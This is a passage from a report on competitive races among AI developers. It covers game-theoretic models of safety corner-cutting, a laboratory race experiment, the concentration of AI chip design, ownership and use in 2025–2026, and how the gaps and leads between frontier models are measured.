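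1/(1 + exp(−m × d))

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is random. A team that is 0.1 ahead has a 62% chance of winning at m = 5 and an 88% chance at m = 20. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety changes the result more often.

When capabilities are public, teams that are far apart learn that cutting corners would probably not change who wins, so they take fewer risks, while teams that are close learn that it might, and cut safety sharply. When capabilities are private, a weak team never finds out that its position is hopeless, so it keeps taking risks. In the paper's main illustration, where enmity is 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6, the point at which a team 0.1 ahead wins about 65% of the time.

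It is hard to say whether AI is above or below such a point. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that a lead is more decisive when progress comes from running known methods on more computing power than when it depends on finding a new algorithm. If so, publishing exact benchmark scores would be riskier when scaling is predictable.

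Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's precautions affect the danger. If both teams' precautions count equally, each team chooses a safety level 45% lower than it would if only the winner's counted, assuming that neither team knows its own capability and that enmity is 0.9. A team that takes more care still gives up as much speed, but its care now has only half as much effect on the danger.

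Their historical cases only partly fit the theory. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. Secrecy and spending grew as the uncertainty shrank, as the model predicts when a race becomes more decisive. But the United States entered the war during the same period, which could also explain the growth.

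In the late 1950s, the United States wrongly believed it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, and it built them quickly. By 1961 it had learned that it was ahead by 40 missiles to 4. The model implies that the United States should then have slowed down, but it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The number of missiles is also a poor measure of how carefully either country built them.

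### Racing against a safety threshold

The teams in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose their safety level once, so a leader cannot slow down and see how its rival responds. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let two firms change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than racing. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as the firm gets further above the threshold.

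At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at the smaller rate β. Suppose that α is 20% a year, β is 15% and g is one half. If both firms race, their profits grow by 5% a year. If both pace, developing at exactly the threshold speed, their profits grow by 2.5% a year and there is no danger. Each firm's profit grows 2.5 percentage points faster when both race than when both pace, a difference of (1 − g)(α − β).

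A leader that slows to half speed while its rival keeps racing gives up much more, because its own progress adds 10% a year instead of 20%, a loss of 10 points, or (1 − g)α. Comparing these two amounts with the yearly risk from racing gives three regions.

| Yearly risk from racing | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 2.5% | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 2.5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
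| Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% | Pacing only |

These percentages are for a risk that is the same at any distance above the threshold. If the risk grows with distance, the paper instead uses the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable.

When the risk is low, firms race because racing is profitable, even allowing for the chance of losing everything. They count only their own profits, so a risk they find acceptable may be far too high for everyone else. In the middle range of risk, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Once the risk is high enough, a leader gains by slowing down at least briefly, even if its rival never does.

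Stronger rivalry (a higher β) widens the middle region by lowering its bottom edge, because firms that race side by side take more of each other's profits and gain less from racing together. The top edge doesn't move. In this model, fierce competition can therefore make cooperation possible, but not certain.

### How the leader and the follower pace

In the pacing equilibrium, tied firms race up to the safety threshold and then move along it together. If they start slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they start too far above it, waiting isn't worth it, so they keep racing.

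A firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. The leader may slow down at once, or it may first go a certain distance above the threshold and then pause until either safety or its rival catches up. If safety is very far behind, the leader never slows down, so a clear lead is not enough to make a firm careful.

Whether the leader does better to slow down or race can depend on what it expects to happen after the gap closes. In one of the paper's examples, the leader is exactly at the safety threshold and the follower is a little way behind. If the follower will start pacing once they are level, the leader does best to slow down now. If the follower will keep racing, slowing down makes the leader safe only briefly and loses its lead, leaving it with 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. An outsider would see the same lead and the same risk in both cases.

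The follower's rush is harmless here, because the danger depends only on the more capable firm. It even helps, since a slower follower would make the leader wait longer and give it less reason to slow down. Stafford and colleagues conclude the opposite about followers because, in their model, a state can cause a disaster with technology that its rival has already learned to use safely. Which model fits AI depends on the type of accident. A follower that repeats a well-understood training method a few months later may add little danger, but one that gives a weaker model more freedom than its safeguards can handle may add a lot.

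### Hidden capabilities and slow news

Developers usually have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between building a capability and deploying it. The capability earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the developer deploys it.

A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival can react, where g is the pacing speed as a fraction of full speed. If g is one half and the lag is six months, the lead is three months of full-speed development. The rival can then race too, but it cannot close the gap.

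The length of the lag determines whether pacing can work only when the risk from racing is intermediate, and then the lag must be short enough. If the risk is low, pacing fails at any lag, while high risk can sustain it at any lag. In the example above, with a discount rate of 8% a year, pacing works under the paper's formula only if the lag is at most three months when racing carries a 2.6% yearly risk. The limit rises to 14 months if the risk is 3%, and to more than three and a half years if it is 4%. Hidden progress damages cooperation most when firms are only just willing to cooperate.

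The paper suggests that evaluators working inside companies, such as those from the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. Each firm would use the reports to check that the other is keeping to the agreed pace. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, by contrast, close rivals use published information about capabilities to decide how much safety to cut. One weakness of the argument is that it assumes undeployed models are harmless, although METR itself has studied the risks of AI agents that companies use internally.

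In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine slow news in a simpler setting, where a firm that stops developing can never start again. In one example, a firm that is level with its rival keeps developing until the hazard reaches 0.80 per unit of time, but a firm whose rival has stopped two units of technology behind stops at 0.42. The leader has less to gain from further progress because it already has most of the market.

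If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before the point where tied firms would want to. If firms find out too slowly, one that stops loses ground while its rival keeps racing, and the race can continue until disaster is certain. However, finding out faster also means a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore undo an agreement to stop early, and a larger improvement can restore it. When trust is low enough, meaning that each firm thinks its rival will probably never stop, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.

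### A race in the laboratory

All of these results assume that developers calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. Each participant, recruited online, played a technology company competing with one other company. The main regressions cover 338 participants.

In every round, each player chose either a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money. An unsafe move also earned more immediately, whatever the other player did.

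Unsafe moves increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything. That chance was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum, one unsafe move carried a 10% risk of a setback and was enough to beat a player who was always safe. Choosing unsafe in every round raised the risk to 90%.

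The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In the 10% version, which the researchers added later, the average rate of unsafe play differed from the rates in the other versions, but the risk level had no significant effect in the main regressions.

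The better-known findings come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns without a prediction fixed in advance. The strongest pattern was that players tended to choose unsafe after their rival had done so. In a regression that includes both players' last moves and the distance between them, the coefficient for the rival's last move is 0.863, which means the odds of an unsafe choice were 2.37 times as high after the rival chose unsafe. A player with an otherwise even chance of choosing unsafe would then have about a 70% chance.

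Part of that effect may come from differences between pairs. The regression that the researchers planned in advance allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, if a player made a safe move in the previous round, an unsafe move by the rival raises the odds by only about 33%. That estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

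The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed regression, when both players had just chosen safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the regression leaves out the player's first move. When the player had just chosen unsafe and the rival safe, the estimate instead links a larger lead to slightly more unsafe play.

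The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Two players who both chose unsafe earned twice as much per round as two who both chose safe, which is a reason to choose unsafe even without a race. Each player risked only their own earnings, so the experiment left out the shared disaster that is central to the models. A player could fall behind by at most half a step per round, so there was little chance to observe a competitor that was hopelessly far behind.

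Unlike the participants, companies also have boards, customers and regulators, and can spend months on a decision. They can hide their progress, while the participants saw each other's position after every round. The experiment gives some reason to think that people copy a rival's unsafe moves, but it cannot show how often a company would do so or how large a gap would change its behaviour.

### Different predictions for leaders, followers and laggards

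The theories mostly agree that a longer lead allows the leader to take more care, but they disagree about whether the leader will do so. Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula implies that it always will, at least when capabilities are public and luck plays no part. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader may not take more care if safety research is far behind or if it expects its rival to race whatever happens. A leader that keeps hurrying despite a lead of several months would count against the formula, but not against Fudenberg and Koh.

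Stafford and colleagues predict that close followers will cut more corners when losing would be worse for them, so two developers at the same distance from the leader could behave very differently. Fudenberg and Koh predict that any follower will move at full speed but add no danger until it catches up. Evidence about the follower's tests and safeguards might separate these predictions, but release dates alone could not, because a reckless follower and a harmless one both move fast.

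If Stafford and colleagues are right, companies far behind the leader should take few risks, since even a reckless attempt to catch up would probably fail. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, these companies keep developing at full speed, partly because development has no direct cost. Real companies have to pay for chips and staff, so one that is far behind seems more likely to stop competing at the frontier or move to a different market.

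If care does rise and fall with distance in this way, the average gap across the industry would be a poor predictor of corner-cutting. Researchers would need to measure how far each developer is from the rivals ahead of it and behind it, and estimate how much it would lose by coming second.

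## Who holds the computing power, and does its concentration drive the race?

The models of unequal races mostly take each developer's distance from its rivals as given. In practice, that distance depends partly on how much computing power each developer can get. Some companies design or make AI chips, others own them, and others use them to train and run AI systems. Concentration differs greatly between these stages.

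### Designing and making the chips

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but has them made by foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs. The largest foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives it 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%. The resulting HHI is about 5,350. These figures include chips for phones, laptops and other products, and TSMC's share of AI processors is probably higher.

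TSMC had no spare capacity that quarter on the production lines that make AI processors. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that people in the company's supply chain thought it was becoming more open about using its bargaining power. However, its challengers Intel and Samsung both had products using 2-nanometre manufacturing, the newest generation, on the market before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

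Chip design is nearly as concentrated. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and Google had about 3.7 million in its own chips, called TPUs. The world total was roughly 20 million, so Nvidia's share was about 65% and Google's about 19%. With Amazon, AMD and Huawei making up most of the rest, the HHI is around 4,700.

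Competition among chip designers is growing. Google has started selling TPUs to other AI developers, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that OpenAI saved about 30% on its computing fleet because it could threaten to switch to TPUs, even before it had deployed any. Microsoft and Meta are also designing chips, but TSMC manufactures Microsoft's latest one, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. More designers can push prices down without adding any manufacturing capacity.

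### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, though they differed a good deal in how much they owned. The table's totals for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which reports Epoch AI's figures. The rest come directly from Epoch AI.

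| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | 12% |
| Meta | 2.31 | 12% |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.55 | 3% |

These seven owners contribute about 1,270 points to the HHI. The remaining fifth of the world's chips belongs to many smaller owners, who add at most 90 points if none of them is bigger than CoreWeave. The index is then between 1,270 and 1,360, which American regulators would call moderately concentrated. If the market is defined as only the five largest owners, the index is about 2,420, which is highly concentrated.

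The estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google is 4.25 million to 5.85 million, which alone could put the figure of 1,270 anywhere from about 1,190 to 1,380. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the five companies' share had risen from about 60% to about two thirds. Its revised estimates show a rise from 63% in early 2024 to 71%. The revision from two thirds to 71% is more than half as large as that rise, although the rise is similar in both versions.

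Chinese companies officially own just over 5% of the total, but Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of American export controls. At the top of that range, the Chinese share would be about 13%. The HHI would barely change, because many companies would share those chips, but some of those companies could be training competitive models.

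### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so chip use is a better guide than chip ownership to who has the computing power to race. The table shows the HHI calculated from Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, as if the five developers were the whole market.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (millions) | 90% range | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | 28.4% | 809 |
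| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6.127 | | 100% | 2,219 |

An HHI of about 2,220 is equivalent to four and a half developers of equal size. Within the 90% ranges of the estimates, the HHI could be as low as about 2,060 if the five developers' computing power were as equal as possible, or as high as about 2,810 if it were as unequal as possible. Both are extreme cases, since each would require all five estimates to be wrong in particular directions. The order of the top two is also unclear, because DeepMind may well have had more computing power than OpenAI.

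The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are not quite comparable. Cloud companies run both developers' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI includes the computing power used for this in Anthropic's total but not in OpenAI's. Including it could increase OpenAI's figure by up to about 25%, which would raise the HHI to about 2,330.

A bigger problem is deciding which developers to count in the market. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only the largest American developers, so it omits Chinese ones. Adding a sixth developer with 500,000 H100-equivalents would lower the index to about 1,950. Counting only OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would raise it to about 3,410.

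The market could also be defined as all AI computing, including the systems that choose advertisements and social media posts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, excluding recently sold chips not yet installed. In this market, the five developers contribute only 325 points to the index. If nobody else used more than OpenAI, the total could not exceed about 970, and regulators would not regard the market as concentrated.

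Uncertainty in the estimates moves the index by a few hundred points, while the choice of market can move it from under 1,000 to over 3,000. For a study of safety races, the five developers are a more sensible market than all AI computing, because a company that uses its chips to rank videos isn't about to release a more capable model. But any market of five firms counts as "highly concentrated", however the chips are divided among them.

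### Who can afford to race

Computing power affects a race most directly by limiting who can enter. Epoch AI estimates that Meta paid about $1.34 per H100-equivalent per hour for rented computing in late 2025. At that price, a new developer would pay about $11.7 billion a year for a million H100-equivalents and still have less computing power than Anthropic had. The cost of keeping up is also rising quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, and the company expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

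More than half of the world's AI computing power was probably outside the five leading labs at the end of 2025, but the leaders' share is growing. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the computing power in operation. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies start with a combined 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. The price of renting AI chips also rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which makes it even harder for newcomers to enter. Whether keeping them out makes the race safer depends partly on the critical market size in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

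Computing power also affects how fast a follower can catch up. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power behind it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI all gave research the same share of their December 2025 computing power, SpaceXAI would then move at about 59% of OpenAI's pace, and Anthropic at about 83%. The relationship is evidently loose. Anthropic had less computing power than OpenAI at the end of 2025 but had the highest-scoring model in November 2026, though it had rented much more computing power in between. Chinese companies have a small share of the world's chips, yet they produce open-weight models that Epoch AI considers not too far behind the best.

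A follower can also gain access to computing power quickly by renting it. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second data centre, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone had a quarter as much computing power as Anthropic had used in total the previous December. If that capacity had moved from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December figures, the HHI for use would have risen from 2,220 to about 2,360. The HHI for ownership would not have changed, even though a leading developer had become much better equipped and a rival had given up half its capacity.

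### Safety work, customers and the next model

A developer must divide its chips among safety research, capability research and customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" available for any of these uses. Anthropic also says that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, so every chip running a safety experiment has an obvious alternative use.

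Gan models a single lab that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and asks which of the other two uses should give up computing power for more safety research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new models arrive, but taking it from capability research delays them, with the same mixed effects on risk as in Gan's race model. The delay also hurts customers, because they wait longer both for better models and for the computing power the lab can give them once capability research is finished.

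Whether it is better to take computing power from customers or from capability research therefore depends on how much of that computing power customers can eventually use. In Gan's baseline, if customers would get more than 63.5% of the total afterwards, the computing power for extra safety work should come from their share. If they would get less, some should come from capability research as well. One frontier lab's accounts for 2026 show at least 73% of its computing costs going to uses other than serving paying customers. With so much going to research, cutting research causes less delay, and Gan finds that research would be the better source for that lab in either case.

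In the model, if customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff period, and the lab does much of the extra safety work early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. The lab can do this without delaying any release, which suggests that a close race need not displace safety research. But the model represents rivals only as a deadline. A real lab that served fewer customers would have less revenue to buy next year's chips, so it might fall behind later.

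A developer's total computing power is therefore a poor measure of how much safety work it does. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured on one kind of safety research over four years. If that meant a fifth of the roughly 103,000 H100-equivalents it was using at the end of 2023, the pledge would come to about 1.2% of what it used two years later. OpenAI could have kept the pledge even as the share of its computing power spent on safety fell.

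### How chip prices affect safety

Concentration among chip suppliers can affect developers through prices. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The two outputs are

performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

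safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α / performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β describe how quickly extra computing power improves safety and performance, and θ (theta) describes how much harder it is to make a system safe as it becomes more capable.

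Jensen and colleagues find that when two identical developers face the same chip price, raising it makes AI safer if θ is greater than α/β and more dangerous if θ is smaller. This is because doubling both kinds of computing power multiplies safety by 2 to the power of α − θβ. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, doubling lowers a developer's chance of avoiding disaster from 90% to 88%, because the better performance adds more risk than the extra safety work removes. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises from 90% to 91%.

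A chip monopolist that charges high prices could therefore slow a dangerous race or deprive developers of the means to make their models safe. The outcome depends on θ, which nobody has measured well. Jensen and colleagues mention one experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly with size, but that was in 2022, and tests of whether a chatbot gives harmful answers may be weak evidence about controlling much more capable systems.

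The results are less predictable when one developer gets cheaper chips than another. A large enough subsidy to one developer pushes the chance of a disaster towards zero, because its rival can hardly compete and the subsidised developer can spend freely on safety. A smaller subsidy can raise the chance of a disaster. The large-subsidy result holds only if the developer values performance solely as a way to win. A company that also wanted a better model for its own sake would keep spending on performance after its rival could no longer compete.

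When θ is high, giving the discount to the more productive developer is safer than giving it to the other. The leader is then under less pressure and can take more care, though when θ is very high it is safer still to subsidise neither. When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, it is better to help the weaker one, because it would cut corners to keep up if the gap widened, much like the frustrated follower in Stafford and colleagues' model.

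Subsidising chips for the more cautious developer doesn't reliably make the race safer. It does if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer thinks safety is far easier to achieve than the cautious one does. But if the developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried one is often safer. The subsidy relieves the competitive pressure on that developer, and its more cautious rival won't cut safety much to compete.

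Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values, so the patterns are unproven and may have exceptions. They also studied only two developers, neither of which could leave the race. In their examples, one developer pays half as much as the other, and discounts that large may exist. Epoch AI suggests that DeepMind's computing costs less than half as much as renting Nvidia chips from a cloud company, because Google designs its own chips and pays no cloud company's profit margin. This advantage has not driven OpenAI or Anthropic out of the race. If the model is right, DeepMind's discount is in the range where it could make the race either safer or more dangerous.

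### Suppliers that are also rivals

SpaceXAI, like Google, rents chips to its rival Anthropic, and SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, rents chips to Google. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A supplier in this position could hold back a rival by charging more or by giving its own lab the newest chips first. It could also come to care less about winning the race, since it earns money when the rival succeeds.

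Cloud companies already take a share of some developers' sales. In 2025, Anthropic paid its cloud partners about $360 million, or 8% of its revenue, for selling its models. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, payments like these reduce the supplier's enmity, because the supplier no longer loses everything if its customer wins. They don't reduce the customer's enmity, because the customer earns nothing if its supplier wins. SpaceXAI may be the clearest case of a developer with much less to lose from coming second, since it could receive up to $15 billion a year from Anthropic.

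However, softer rivalry doesn't always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is the only equilibrium when risk is below a certain level, and softer rivalry raises that level. If ties between the firms in their example reduced the profit each takes from the other, from 15% to 10% a year, the level would rise from 2.5% to 5% a year. The model assumes that the loss is the same for both firms, so it fits a mutual shareholding better than a cloud contract.

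Suppliers may also learn what their customers are doing. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Google might therefore notice that Anthropic had begun a large training run, while Anthropic couldn't see Google's runs. This could help with an agreement to slow down, because the customer would find it harder to make progress in secret. Without an agreement, the supplier would get early warning of a customer's release and could hurry its own. Contracts may forbid suppliers from using customer information this way, but a customer that competes with its supplier might still worry about it.

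These relationships can change faster than the ownership of chips. OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, but it received nothing after a renegotiation in April 2026. Market share cannot capture this change in what each company gains from the other's sales.

### How well chip shares predict care

The five largest owners' share of the world's computing power rose by eight percentage points in seven quarters, or about 0.4 points a month. Developers decide how long to test a model over days or weeks. Even if ownership strongly affected how carefully companies test, it changes too slowly to explain why a company tested one model for a month and the next for a week. The ownership data are also imprecise about timing, because Epoch AI dates most chips by when the manufacturer recorded the sale, and they can take months to start running.

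The computing power that developers use changes much faster, but its HHI does not. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 OpenAI used about 386,000 H100-equivalents, DeepMind 420,000 and Anthropic 209,000, which gives an HHI of about 3,580 for those three. Over the next year, OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled, DeepMind's nearly quadrupled and Anthropic's grew almost sixfold, but the HHI fell only to about 3,410. Because the HHI depends only on shares, it changes little when all developers grow at similar rates, although that growth could well affect how quickly dangerous capabilities arrive.

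Chip ownership is a poor guide even to which companies are in the race. Microsoft and Amazon own more chips than Meta, but Epoch AI considers their internal labs much less advanced than Meta's or Google's. The number of chips a company uses is a better guide, since a company without access to hundreds of thousands of them is unlikely to train a leading model soon. But it doesn't show which of the companies with enough chips will cut corners on safety.

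The dates of large computing contracts could be more informative than any company's share of computing power. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, its rivals had a new reason to expect better models from Anthropic some months later. If they shortened their safety tests after such news, and not at other times, that would be evidence that access to chips affects how careful developers are by changing what they expect their rivals to do.

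## How close are the leading models, and how long does a lead last?

Chip contracts give a developer only indirect evidence of how soon a rival might release a better model. Rivals' current models are stronger evidence, but researchers measure the gap between two models in several ways, and the results can differ by months.

### How researchers measure a gap

One common measure is a composite index, such as the one from Artificial Analysis, which chooses its own tests and weights. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave 30% of the weight to agent tasks (long jobs that a model carries out by itself), 30% to general abilities, 20% to coding and 20% to scientific reasoning. The choice of tests affects the scores considerably. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. By September it had introduced harder tests, and the same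 two models scored 50 and 47.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies less on weights that somebody has to choose. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes the method. For each of more than 50 benchmarks, Epoch AI estimates a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. In the usual form of this method,

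expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one with 155 should score 73%. Epoch AI looks for the capabilities that best predict all the observed scores, so it can rate a model that lacks scores on some benchmarks.

Another method is to ask users. On the website Arena, people vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The ratings work much as they do in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Fable 5 has a rating of 1506 and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 has 1505, so users should prefer each about half the time. On the ECI, however, Fable 5 leads by more than five points. Both models are probably good enough at everyday questions that voters can hardly tell them apart.

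Gaps in months are easier to compare with a testing schedule than gaps in score. A backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present score. That score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models, so the gap is a range. A forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present score, so it requires a forecast.

These methods disagree about how Kimi K3 compares with Fable 5. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 scored 57, three points below Fable 5 and one above Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older than Kimi K3. That put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier. But scaling01's preliminary ECI score for Kimi K3 was 155.5, against 160 for Fable 5. That score placed Kimi K3 between OpenAI models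 from February and March, or 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 in user votes on web pages the models had built.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is strong at coding and agent tasks, which count heavily in the Artificial Analysis index. It is weaker at hard mathematics, where it did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. A developer worried about losing coding customers might therefore see Moonshot as a few weeks behind, while one worried about scientific research might see it as five months behind.

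### How long leads last

GPT-4 led for 352 days, according to Epoch AI, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The next-longest lead was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models led the index, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead "changed hands 17 times" and suggests that competition has become much fiercer. The number is right if it includes Claude 3 Opus overtaking GPT-4, but the lead often passed from one OpenAI model to another. In Epoch AI's list of leaders from September 2024 to June 2026, the leading model changed 12 times but the leading company only five times. Google DeepMind took the lead twice, for about three weeks each time. OpenAI held it for the rest of the period, more than 90% of those 21 months, until Anthropic took it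 with Fable 5.

The three longest leads after GPT-4's all began in 2024, so individual models seem to lose first place faster now. But OpenAI's three unbroken runs in first place in that period lasted about six, seven and six months, with no sign of getting shorter. Much of the faster turnover may reflect more frequent releases.

Some of the changes are also too small to trust. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new lead, and old scores can shift when it adds benchmarks and models. In the version of the scores behind the seven-week figure, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 and Anthropic's Fable 5 has 161.0, so Anthropic did not take the lead in June 2026. In the version that the news site ProPakistani reported, Fable 5 leads 161 to 160. In a third version, which Epoch AI used to study open-weight models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro would have led for two weeks early in 2026, adding two more changes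 in which company led.

The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents about 26 days of progress. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Fable 5 is 11 points wide, or more than nine months of progress. Part of that uncertainty probably affects all models in the same way, which would make the difference between two models more certain than either score. Even so, the index cannot reliably distinguish a three-week lead from a tie.

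### The leading companies in late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored 59% to Fable's 52% on a test of complex computer work, while Fable did better on long office projects and scientific coding. By November, on a later version of the index, Anthropic led with 65 points to OpenAI's 62 and Google's 60. Google then released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored slightly higher than the company's previous model.

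Anthropic and OpenAI have held the top two places since the summer, while third place went to Moonshot in July, Meta in September and Google in November. Google's recovery shows why it is risky to declare that a company has dropped out of the race. In July, scaling01 put Google behind Chinese developers on this index and thought its trend looked poor, but four months later Google was within five points of the lead.

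DeepSeek is a more likely example of a company that has fallen behind. Its R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, but its best model scored 36 in September 2026, which was 17 points below the leaders and lower than models from three other Chinese companies.

Rankings on a single kind of work can differ from overall rankings. On a test of tax work, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* found that the best Anthropic model met a demanding standard on 10.8% of attempts, compared with 6% for Meta's Muse Wonder, 5% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 4.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was second overall that autumn but fourth among companies on this test, although it was only slightly behind Meta and SpaceXAI.

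### Open-weight and Chinese models

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but not every leading Chinese model is open-weight. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which users could not download, had the highest ECI score of any Chinese model. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored half a point lower.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight ECI points, since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months, or seven points. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb uses Artificial Analysis scores instead and finds that the gap has shrunk from almost ten months in late 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months.

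| Models compared with the closed or American frontier | Index | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, average since January 2026 | ECI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | ECI | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 |

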